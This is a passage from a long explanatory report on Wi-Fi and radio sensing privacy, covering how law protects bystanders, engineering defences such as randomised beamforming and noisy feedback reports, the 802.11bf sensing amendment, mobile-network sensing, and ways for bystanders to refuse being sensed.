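Supporters of technology-neutral law can cite Illinois, where legislators in 2008 listed the biometrics they knew about and left out gait recognition. The GDPR never mentions Wi-Fi sensing, but its definitions cover it because they depend on what the data reveal. *Kyllo* similarly protects the inside of a home whether police use thermal imaging or radio sensing. A statute specific to Wi-Fi sensing could become outdated as quickly as the Illinois list, and might not cover radar.

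Critics reply that privacy laws assume people know when someone is collecting their data. People who are unaware of a sensor can't consent or object to it, ask for a copy of the data or complain to a regulator. Signs would help in a café, but a visitor who sees one on a friend's front door can avoid the sensor only by leaving. European regulators also expect people to see a warning before they enter the area under surveillance, which with Wi-Fi may include the flat upstairs.

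This objection is strongest where the law lets a company continue unless somebody opts out, as California's largely does. It is weaker against Article 9 and Washington's law, which generally prohibit a company from collecting or using biometric data without consent, so passers-by are protected because they can't consent. Legislators can therefore protect bystanders by prohibiting identification unless the person has agreed, and use other rules for sensors that detect only movement.

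In Europe, existing law probably protects bystanders adequately from a business that openly identifies people by gait. It protects them less well from a motion log in a shared home, where the household exemption covers the person who turned the sensor on. In most American states, the law offers bystanders little protection. Enforcement is a problem everywhere, because people who don't know a sensor is there are unlikely to complain. Regulators could inspect the companies that sell and operate sensing systems without waiting for complaints, but a passive receiver in a neighbour's flat would still be very hard to find.

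## Whether signals can be made to reveal less

The law can do little about a receiver that nobody finds, but engineers can try to make its recordings less useful. They call this obfuscation: altering a radio signal so that it still carries data but reveals less about the people nearby. Encrypting the data doesn't achieve this, because an eavesdropper who can't read the data can still use the training pattern in each packet to measure how a passing body disturbed the signal.

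### Sending fewer reports

The simplest remedy would be for routers to request beamforming reports less often, which a manufacturer could arrange with a software update. To test whether this would protect people, Todt and colleagues removed reports evenly from each recorded walk and retrained their network on the rest. Its accuracy in recognising the walker fell only slightly.

This is probably because each report contains hundreds of angles, so a thinned-out recording still held thousands of numbers. Retraining also helped, because the network could learn to recognise people from sparse recordings.

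Using fewer CSI readings lowered accuracy more, although cutting them from about 1,240 to 620 per walk raised it slightly, perhaps because the simple network loses information from the start of a long recording. But every packet the router sends yields a CSI reading, so the router can provide fewer readings only by sending less data.

Todt and colleagues also reviewed more elaborate defences and found "no promising approaches for a real-world mitigation". They say in one passage that existing defences cannot protect against BFI sensing, and in another that it remains unclear whether they can. The second statement is fairer, because they tested none of those defences.

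### Distorting the signal at the router

A router can disguise the channel by distorting each packet before sending it. If it distorts the training pattern and the data in the same way, an ordinary receiver corrects for the distortion along with the channel and reads the data as usual. With a distortion c and a real channel H, every receiver measures c·H. The router changes c from packet to packet, so an eavesdropper can't easily tell whether a change in the measurement came from c or from somebody moving.

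This can hide CSI, but a distortion that is the same at every antenna does not change BFI. The client reports the angles of Vₖ as BFI, and multiplying the whole channel matrix by one number changes only Uₖ and Σₖ. A distortion that differs between antennas does change Vₖ, but it may also make the router aim its beam badly and lose packets.

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey, describes a variation called Secur-Fi, in which the transmitter switches between antennas in a planned pattern so that an eavesdropper sees what looks like real human movement.

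An eavesdropper with better equipment may get around distortion of the training pattern. *Sensing-Secure ISAC* (Han, Meng and Masouros, 2025) describes a passive radar that records the signal coming straight from the transmitter and compares it with the echo from a person. Both signals contain the same distortion, so the comparison removes it.

Their own design is meant to confuse this kind of radar. The transmitter puts more power into some frequencies than others in a repeating pattern, so an eavesdropper who matches the echo against the direct signal sees ghost targets at false distances. A receiver that knows the transmitted signal can divide it out and remove the ghosts, but this amplifies the noise at the weaker frequencies. Uneven power can also reduce the data rate, so the operator has to balance data rate, authorised sensing and protection.

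Han and colleagues support the design with calculations and numerical results, not a working transmitter. They assume that the eavesdropper doesn't know the transmitted signal in advance. That assumption may not hold for Wi-Fi, because a receiver can recover a packet's encrypted bits without decrypting them and use them to reconstruct much of the signal. The method would also leave BFI unchanged if the router used the same power pattern at every antenna.

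### Randomising the beam

*Physical-Layer Privacy via Randomized Beamforming Against Adversarial Wi-Fi Sensing* (Cominelli, Shahcheraghi and colleagues, 2024) presents BeamDancer, a defence that runs on ordinary Wi-Fi products. BeamDancer adds a random number to each angle in the client's beamforming report. The router steers its next packets according to the altered angles, so the mixture of signals from its antennas keeps changing. An eavesdropper measures the product of the real channel and this changing mixture.

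The team tested BeamDancer in a room of about 46 square metres, with a person standing at one of eight spots and eavesdropping routers at four places. For each strength of randomisation, they trained a new neural network on 6,000 readings per spot. When the random numbers covered 10% of each angle's range, the network located the person as well as it did without randomisation. When they covered the whole range, the network did no better than guessing, which is right one time in eight.

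This is a fairly demanding test, because the attacker retrained on protected signals. But the network classified each reading separately, so it could not combine several to reduce the randomness. A second program, which grouped short sequences of readings without using labels, also failed to separate the eight spots at full strength.

The researchers then tried to estimate a walker's speed, and found that averaging over time did not correct the estimates. This is only weak evidence about BeamDancer, because the estimates were also wrong with ordinary beamforming. They were fairly accurate only when the team froze the beam.

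Full randomisation weakened the received signal by about 4 dB. The effect on data depended on whether the router and client had a clear line between them. The table shows the percentage of packets that arrived, with automatic retransmission switched off:

| Place | No defence | 10% of range | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Corridor, clear line | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 96.5 |
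| Corridor, behind concrete pillars | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 67.9 |

In the open, most users would hardly notice the loss. But behind the pillars, the setting that gave full protection lost almost a third of the packets, and many homes have walls between the router and the devices that use it.

BeamDancer also alters BFI, because the client sends out the randomised angles, but the team did not test it against an eavesdropper who collects the reports. Cominelli and colleagues argue that the reports would be of little use because the client may move around. But some clients, such as televisions, stay in place, and LeakyBeam and BFId both worked with stationary clients.

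Over many reports from an unchanging room, the published algorithm would also reveal the true angle through the pattern of its results. It uses whole numbers from −32 to 31 for one kind of angle and folds any result outside that range back inside. If the true value is 10, even full randomisation never produces a number below −22, and it produces each number from 22 to 31 twice as often as each number from −22 to 21.

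### Randomising the reports

Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, designed a defence specifically for BFI and presented part of it at a conference in 2026. A client normally rounds each angle to the nearest permitted level. In their design it sometimes chooses the level on the other side of the true angle:

P(nearer level) = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

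The designer sets ε, and a smaller value means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the client chooses the nearer level only 52.5% of the time. If Δ is the gap between levels and κ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the mean squared error is:

(Δ²/12)(4 − 3κ)

Even at ε = 0, the error is only four times that of ordinary rounding, so the router can still aim its beam well if the levels are fine enough. The reports keep their standard format, and routers need no changes.

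The formula provides a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. No report may be more than e^ε times as likely for one angle as for another. In the basic design, this limit covers only angles that lie between the same two levels. A person crossing a room can move the angles much further, and the guarantee does not cover such changes. Seif and colleagues also offer a version that can report any level, which extends the guarantee to all angles but makes the beam less accurate.

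They tested the idea in 1,000 simulated trials. An eavesdropper used the reports to judge whether somebody was still, walking, jogging or running, while the client replaced some angles with random choices from neighbouring levels:

| Chance of randomising an angle | Eavesdropper's error rate | Average beamforming gain, compared with ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 99% |
| 30% | Over 50% | Over 75% |
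| 100% | About 73% | About 54% |

Random guessing among the four activities would be wrong 75% of the time. A connection that needs at least 80% of the ideal gain lost about 70% of its packets under full randomisation. The 30% setting is more practical, but the eavesdropper is still right nearly twice as often as random guessing would be.

The simulated eavesdropper applied a fixed formula for speed and did not retrain on the randomised reports, whereas the Karlsruhe network did retrain on thinned-out ones. An eavesdropper could also weaken the protection by averaging reports. If the random errors are independent, averaging 100 reports reduces them about tenfold. This would work best against someone sitting still, since a person walking may pass in a few seconds.

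The formal guarantee also weakens over time. Seif and colleagues say total leakage grows with the square root of the number of reports, and call this "well controlled". At ten reports a second, a client sends 10,000 in about 17 minutes, which by their rule multiplies the leakage by about 100. An ε of 0.1 then becomes about 10, and since e¹⁰ is roughly 22,000, the guarantee rules out little.

This work partly answers Todt and colleagues' judgement that no practical defence exists. It shows that a phone maker might protect BFI without waiting for a new Wi-Fi standard, but nobody appears to have tried it on real devices or against software that identifies people by gait. Xiao and colleagues also propose obfuscating BFI packets to stop LeakyBeam, with minimal changes to hardware. Defending BFI has become more important since Zhang and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can reconstruct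 approximate CSI from BFI reports, which means a network that protects only its CSI still exposes a usable approximation of it.

### Reflecting surfaces and false movement

Other defences change the room instead of the router's software. An intelligent reflecting surface is a panel of elements that can change how they reflect radio waves. IRShield uses one to vary the reflections continually, which masks the changes a person causes. PhyCloak uses a repeater to send out altered copies of the router's signal, which an eavesdropper receives as extra echoes. Todt and colleagues put AntiSense in the same group and describe it as a device that repeats the signal with added noise.

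These devices have an advantage over distortion at the router because they change the channel itself. The client measures the false movement and should include it in its reports, so the devices may disturb BFI as well as CSI, though compression could remove some of the effect.

Cominelli and colleagues describe practical problems with three defenses. PhyCloak's protection depends strongly on where the router, the repeater and the eavesdropper are, and it needs such precise timing that its developers emulated the hardware with a software radio. Another design aims interference with a rotating antenna, but an eavesdropper can predict the rotation. IRShield changes the strength of the received signal but leaves the phase available to an eavesdropper, and its panel has to be in the right place.

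RF-Protect defends against radar with reflectors that create echoes where nobody is standing. A generative model moves these false echoes along realistic human paths. This could make an empty house look occupied, which would help against a burglar, but it would not stop someone from passively recording Wi-Fi.

The same tools can defeat sensing that a household wants. Zhang and colleagues cite RIStealth, which used a reflecting surface to make moving people undetectable. A burglar could use something similar against a home that uses its router as a motion detector.

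### Keys that preserve authorised sensing

A household may want to stop strangers from sensing its home while keeping its own fall detector working. Alghisi, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Beam*, adapted BeamDancer's method to do this. The router varies its beam, and authorised receivers get the settings it used so they can recover the real channel. In tests with software radios, unauthorised devices located a person correctly about 20% of the time, compared with almost 100% for authorised ones.

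An earlier system, mimoCrypt, scrambled only the training pattern, so ordinary Wi-Fi devices could no longer decode the data. Alghisi and colleagues avoid this by applying the same settings to the whole packet. Their method needs extra fields in the packet header for authorised sensing, and they designed it for future Wi-Fi standards.

Such a key protects the operator's control over sensing more than it protects guests. If an internet provider's gateway has the key, the provider can still detect the neighbour through the wall, but other eavesdroppers cannot.

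PrivyWave, Gao and colleagues' defence against covert heartbeat monitoring, hides the wearer's heart rate among three false ones. The wearer carries a foil-coated silicone pouch in a chest pocket, and a pump inflates it in a rhythm that combines the false rates. A radar then detects four plausible heart rates. The wearer holds a key that lets an authorised radar filter out the false ones, while an eavesdropper without the key has a one-in-four chance of picking the real one. Without the key, the radar's average error rose from 5.8 to 21.3 beats per minute. The device transmits nothing, so it does not slow down Wi-Fi.

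The protection was less consistent in further tests with one volunteer. In a kitchen, the unauthorised radar's error was only 0.8 beats per minute, slightly smaller than the authorised radar's, and the team did not establish why. The prototype also needs an external power supply, so the wearer has to stay in one place.

An eavesdropper who listens for long enough might pick out the real heartbeat, because a real pulse drifts while the decoys keep to their programmed rates. Gao and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, since it treats each heartbeat as a single fixed frequency. They do acknowledge a faster attack, in which somebody startles the wearer and watches which pulse speeds up. PrivyWave also doesn't hide the wearer's presence or gait, and the team tested it against radar and sound but not BFI.

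### When a camera is watching too

None of these defences alters what a camera records. If RF-Protect places a phantom in a hallway and the video shows an empty hallway, software can discard the phantom. An attacker can also use the video to label the protected radio recordings, then retrain a model on them. A fusion system that has learned to rely less on a noisy sensor can fall back on the video.

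Obfuscation could still protect someone in a room without a camera, but hiding their gait may not be enough. If a video doorbell records a lone visitor arriving, the timing can link that visitor to movement detected indoors. A defence would have to hide the movement itself or add false movement that could not be ruled out from the doorbell footage. Neither would hide the device identifiers that a visitor's phone or watch broadcasts.

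### Who can install a defence

Seif and colleagues note that ordinary Wi-Fi equipment has no built-in protection against this kind of sensing. If manufacturers added some, most bystanders would still depend on someone else to use it:

| Defence | Who would have to install it | Effect on BFI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reports | Router's maker or owner | Identification still works |
| Same distortion at every antenna | Router's maker or owner | None |
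| BeamDancer | Maker or owner of each client | Alters the reports, but untested against someone who collects them |
| Random rounding (Seif and colleagues) | Maker or owner of each client | Reduces leakage in simulation |
| Let It Beam | Makers of the router and authorised receivers | Designed for CSI |
| Surfaces and repeaters | Whoever controls the room | Unclear |
| PrivyWave | The wearer | Untested |

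Visitors could install a client-side defence on their own phones, but it would change only the phone's reports, which describe the paths between the phone and the router. The host's television would still send accurate reports, and the visitor's body would still affect them. Passers-by have even less influence, because all the equipment may belong to a café they never enter.

A simpler step for householders is to connect the television and printer by cable and switch off Wi-Fi on both devices, which removes the stationary clients most useful to an eavesdropper. Judging by how badly BFId performed from a new viewpoint, moving the router could also make an attacker's existing training data much less useful, but only until the attacker collects and labels new recordings.

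Metal can also help. A metal window coating that weakens the signal by 30 dB would cut its range in open air by a factor of about 32, so a laptop that could record packets from 20 metres away would have to be within about 60 centimetres. In a real building, the signal would escape through whichever wall or window blocked it least, and the metal would also weaken mobile phone reception.

Guests can remove one source of reports by switching off Wi-Fi on their own phones, and can ask the host about other sources. Walking differently is unlikely to help much, because BFId still recognised people reliably when they hurried or carried a crate.

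### Jamming

A bystander who cannot change the router could use a jammer, which transmits noise so that nearby receivers cannot make out the signal. This could stop an eavesdropper from decoding BFI, but it would also disrupt the network and possibly the neighbours' networks, so Cominelli and colleagues reject it as impractical. They also describe a defence against the sensing of finger movements that creates strong interference on neighbouring Wi-Fi channels, and argue that it reduces the network's capacity.

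Jamming is also illegal in many countries. In the United States, federal law forbids using or selling jammers, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio there, allows no exception for private homes. The ban on deliberate interference also covers methods other than transmitting noise. In 2014 Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after staff at a Nashville hotel used a Wi-Fi monitoring system to disconnect guests from their own hotspots. Deliberate interference with radio communications is also an offence under British law.

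A pouch that moves in the wearer's pocket and a sheet of metal on the wearer's own wall are not jammers. A repeater is legally riskier because it transmits. If a neighbour used one to confuse sensing in the flat next door and it also disrupted the Wi-Fi there, a regulator could treat that as deliberate interference.

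## What standards and sellers of sensing systems could change

A passer-by has no control over a café's router, but a few organisations can change how millions of routers work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes the Wi-Fi standard. The companies that sell routers and sensing services choose which optional parts of the standard to use and what to do with the data.

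### The Wi-Fi sensing amendment

IEEE approved 802.11bf, the amendment that adds sensing to the Wi-Fi standard, on 28 May 2025 and published it on 26 September 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Some press coverage in 2026 still described it as forthcoming. Companies do not have to use the amendment, and several had sold Wi-Fi sensing for years without it.

The amendment standardises how devices take and exchange measurements at frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz. It mentions presence detection, motion detection and gesture classification as possible applications, but leaves the software that interprets the measurements to the seller. A router that only detects movement and one that recognises people by gait could both comply.

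The amendment affects bystanders most by making channel state information (CSI), which most network cards discard, much easier to obtain. Devices can send CSI to each other in a common format, for channels up to 320 MHz wide. At that width, a simple analysis can separate two signal paths whose lengths differ by about 94 cm, half the difference needed at 160 MHz.

The amendment also requires a transmitter to use the same antennas in the same order throughout a session, so that changes in the equipment don't look like movement. Defences such as BeamDancer vary the beam on purpose, but an eavesdropper could ignore the packets BeamDancer disguises and measure the steady test packets instead.

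### How a sensing session works

The device that asks for a measurement is the initiator, and the one that answers is the responder. A session has five stages:

1. The two devices tell each other what they can do, including how many sessions they support.
2. The initiator sends a request. It sets the bandwidth and specifies whether the responder should transmit test packets, receive them or both, and whether it should report its measurements.
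3. The responder accepts, declines or suggests other settings, normally within 20 milliseconds.
4. One device sends test packets, and the other measures the CSI and reports it if asked. A router can run this stage with several devices at once, after checking which are available.
5. Either device can end the session at any time. It also ends if a timer runs out before the next measurement.

A device can therefore refuse to take part, but the initiator can send another request after 31 seconds at most, because the responder sets the waiting time in whole seconds in a five-bit field. A device can also announce that it supports zero sessions, which signals other devices not to send requests. Phone makers could offer this as a setting, though it would not stop the host's television from supplying measurements. A person without a device has no part in the negotiation.

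An optional feature called sensing by proxy lets a device ask the router to collect sensing measurements from other devices and pass them on. The requesting device doesn't need to have joined the network, and the amendment recommends that the router accept the request if it can meet the technical requirements. The procedure has no step for asking the householder's permission. In principle, a phone on the pavement could request measurements of the rooms inside, so manufacturers should leave this feature out or restrict it to devices that the householder has approved.

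The amendment could also help visitors find out about sensing. A router that supports the amendment must include that fact in its reply to a device looking for networks, so a phone could warn its owner. The warning would show only that the router can sense, not that anyone is using it for sensing. There would be no warning for routers that use a manufacturer's own sensing method instead.

### Protection for the new reports

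The amendment defines both ordinary and protected sensing reports. A router can require devices outside its network to agree on encryption keys before they start a session, or require this only for channels wider than 20 MHz. If it does neither, an outside device can take part without encryption.

The test packets are more exposed than the reports. Wi-Fi has an option, developed for secure distance measurement, that replaces the public training pattern with one known only to the two devices, but IEEE requires devices to leave it off for sensing. An outsider with a suitable receiver should therefore be able to measure CSI from the test packets, even if the reports are encrypted. However, the outsider would measure the path to their own receiver, and the failure of the earlier CSI method in the LeakyBeam tests suggests that walls can make this measurement less informative about the room.

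### Encrypting beamforming feedback

The amendment does not change ordinary beamforming feedback information (BFI), which Todt and colleagues want the industry to protect or abandon.

Encryption would stop LeakyBeam, which needs to read the angles in the reports, but it would leave other observers with access:

| Observer | What encrypted BFI would change |
|---|---|
| Outsider without the password | Cannot read the angles, but can still measure signal strength or CSI |
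| Someone who knows the Wi-Fi password | May be able to decrypt the reports under WPA2, the older security system, but not under WPA3 |
| Router's owner | Nothing, if the router's software gives access to the reports |
| Internet provider that controls the router | Nothing |
| Intruder who has taken over the router | Nothing |

WPA2 is weaker here because someone who knows a shared password and records a device joining the network can work out that device's keys. A café that displays its password on the wall would protect its customers from people who don't know the password, but not from one another.

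The usual objection to encrypting BFI is that it adds delay. After a test packet, a client may have only 16 microseconds to start sending its report. The sensing amendment gives devices more time by letting them report the previous measurement instead of the current one. That works for many sensing applications, but less well for aiming a beam at a moving phone. To encrypt BFI, manufacturers would probably have to use faster encryption hardware or accept a slightly worse beam.

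Encryption would also hinder some harmless uses. Wang and colleagues value BFI because ordinary devices send it in a standard form, so developers don't have to modify them. A separately sold fall detector could no longer read the BFI reports unless the network's operator gave it access.

Older devices are harder to protect because the client and the router must both support the change. A new router cannot make a ten-year-old television encrypt its reports. The router could stop requesting BFI from such devices, but their connections might become slower. If it kept requesting BFI, the unencrypted reports would still expose the household.

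Abandoning BFI would avoid the need for encryption. A router can estimate the channel from packets that the client sends anyway, because radio waves follow the same paths in both directions. This method needs careful calibration and may aim the beam less accurately. Outsiders would no longer have reports to read, but the router would still measure how people disturb the channel.

### The privacy amendment

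A separate amendment, 802.11bi, is titled "Enhanced Service with Data Privacy Protection" in IEEE's list of projects. It came out on 23 October 2026, according to IEEE's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*. The project has dealt mainly with device identifiers, including ways for a client to change its address without disconnecting.

Changing a device's address should make it harder for an outsider to follow a phone, and perhaps to tell which reports of beamforming feedback information (BFI) come from which client. But a television that never moves will send similar angles before and after its address changes, so a listener might still match them. To stop outsiders reading movement from BFI, a standard has to hide the contents of the reports as well as the sender.

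### Sensing by mobile networks

Mobile networks could extend radio sensing from buildings to whole streets. Engineers want base stations in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to detect objects with the same signals that carry calls and data. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes mobile network standards, began with a study of sensing in 5G. The study, TR 22.837, describes 32 uses, including detecting intruders around a home and pedestrians on a motorway. A 2025 report on 6G sensing from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) describes 18 uses, including recognising human movement. ETSI has also taken up security and privacy in a separate study.

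3GPP's requirements for 5G sensing, TS 22.137, include protecting sensing data from eavesdroppers. As with Wi-Fi, this protects people from outsiders but not from the operator. It doesn't notify pedestrians that a base station is sensing the street or give them a way to refuse.

Consent is difficult because mobile networks organise it around subscriptions. Under 3GPP's security specification, TS 33.501, an operator records a user's consent with the user's other subscription data. This works when the operator wants to use data from a customer's phone, but a reflection from a pedestrian carries no subscriber number. To find out whether the pedestrian had agreed, the operator would first have to link the reflection to a phone, which would identify somebody who had been anonymous. The operator would have no consent record for a child without a phone or a customer of another network.

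Operators could avoid asking each pedestrian for consent by limiting what their systems sense. A system that warns drivers about people on a motorway needs to detect that someone is in the road, but it doesn't need to track that person home or keep a record of their gait.

### Keeping less data

Sellers of fall detectors could have the device process its own radio measurements and then delete them. A thief who broke into the seller's servers would then find no gait recordings, and police who asked for the seller's records would get only the alarms.

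Reporting less detail also helps protect privacy. Suppose a daughter wants to know that her father is up and about. A minute-by-minute log of whether somebody moved contains 1,440 entries a day and shows when he sleeps, goes out and has visitors. A single message at ten o'clock with a yes or no for any movement that morning may be enough, and it reveals almost nothing about a visitor who comes in the afternoon.

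The sensing amendment includes an option that is meant to save network capacity but could also support this approach. The responder first sends a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the channel has changed, and sends the full CSI only if the number reaches a threshold. A seller could set the threshold high enough to ignore small movements such as breathing. But the responder still measures the channel in detail, and a software update could lower the threshold.

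Sellers could also make the shortest useful storage period the default and require the householder to choose anything longer.

### Adding noise to shared data

Some companies want to send more detailed measurements out of the building, for instance to train software on recordings from many homes. Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, propose adding noise first. They turn CSI into spectrograms, as XModal-ID does, and limit the size of the values. They then estimate which parts matter most for the intended task and add less noise to those parts.

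Like Seif and colleagues' random rounding, the method aims at differential privacy. Here the limit is:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the process that adds the noise, x and x′ are two sets of data that differ in one protected item, and S is any set of possible results. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose the protected item is one person's recording, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the data include it. If δ is negligible, seeing the released data can make the observer at most 62% sure when ε is 0.5, and 88% sure when ε is 2.

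Yilmaz and colleagues tested values in this range on data for recognising activities, estimating several people's poses and measuring breathing. They report that accuracy was better than with evenly spread noise, and that attacks that try to infer identity or location were much less successful. A buyer would also need to know how much accuracy the system loses compared with using no noise.

That loss depends on what the guarantee covers. If it covers everything in a single recording, it has to hide what the person was doing as well as who they were. With ten equally likely activities, no software could then identify the right one more often than:

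e^ε / (e^ε + 9)

This is about 15% when ε is 0.5 and 45% when ε is 2. At ε = 2, a fall detector that raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless recordings can catch at most about 7% of falls. If a company advertises much better results with the same ε, its privacy guarantee must cover something narrower than the whole recording.

Differential privacy is therefore better suited to statistics about many people, such as how busy a shop is at noon, than to an alarm about one person. It may also protect a guest who visits once better than a resident, who appears in thousands of recordings. The possible leakage from those recordings adds up unless the company limits the total for each person.

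### Proving which model ran

People outside the company can't easily check any of these promises. A router that detects only movement looks the same as one that also recognises gait. Akgul and colleagues designed ZK-SenseLM to let an auditor check what a sensing system did without seeing the radio data.

The system first makes a cryptographic commitment to a short stretch of radio data, which fixes the data without revealing them. It runs a registered model on the data and records the result and the model's confidence. If the confidence is below a registered threshold, the system gives no answer. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the inputs. The proof links the recorded result to the committed data, the version of the model and the threshold.

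If a company registered a motion detector and then replaced it with a gait recogniser, the new model's results would fail the check. Akgul and colleagues report that the proofs are small and quick to verify, and that the system detects altered or replayed records. Their paper has unreliable references, so while it shows that somebody has proposed this design, it is weaker evidence that the design is ready for use.

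Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculations the company chose to log. The company could send a copy of the same radio data to a second model without logging it. The proof also starts with the committed data, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as a signature from tamper-resistant hardware, that the data came from the sensor.

The proof also cannot show that the person sensed had agreed to it. A company could add the subscriber's digital signature to each record, but a guest or a neighbour would not have signed. If a guest did sign on a phone, the signature would show that somebody using the phone had agreed, but not that this was the person sensed.

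### Letting bystanders refuse

For cameras, researchers have built ways for bystanders to signal refusal themselves. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes a phone camera that blurs a bystander's face on request, before it stores or sends the video. To ask for this, the bystander can swipe a hand across their face, carry a small flashing LED or wear an ultra-wideband tag, which uses short radio pulses to give its distance and direction.

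The hand gesture costs nothing and takes effect in about 160 milliseconds, but it works only within 3 metres. The tag works in any light and handles several people at once, but it takes about two seconds and needs special hardware. In a preliminary study, users strongly preferred the tag because it was discreet. The software checks that a signal comes from close to the face to be blurred, so that one person can't easily change another's choice.

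BLINDSPOT has to detect and track a face before blurring it. This is tolerable because the phone does this processing and can discard the original picture. BLINDSPOT protects only people filmed by a device that runs the software, and leaves their clothes, posture and gait visible.

Letting bystanders refuse is difficult with cameras and harder with radio sensing. A person could refuse with a gesture, but the sensor would have to monitor everyone to detect it. Recognising people who had refused in advance would be worse, because the company would need a database of their gaits. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou make a similar criticism of Cardea, an earlier camera system that required people to register their faces.

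A tag avoids the database, but the sensor has to identify which reflection comes from the wearer. A radar with fine resolution might match the tag's position to a body and delete that person's data. An ordinary 5 GHz router has much coarser resolution and could easily delete the data of the person sitting next to the wearer instead. A permanent code for each tag would give others one more device identifier to track, so all tags would have to send the same message. People without a tag would remain unprotected.

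A simpler design would pause sensing for the whole room when the sensor receives a refusal, so the system would not have to match the refusal to a particular body. A child or a guest without a tag could trigger the same pause with a button on the wall. But a burglar could press the button too, and a guest could switch off a fall detector that the host depends on. Sellers could reduce the conflict by keeping emergency alarms on when a refusal stops identification and the recording of a history, with a light to show which mode is on.

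Such a system would work only if sellers chose to build it and owners left it on. The law could require a café to honour the signal, but a neighbour with a hidden receiver would ignore it.
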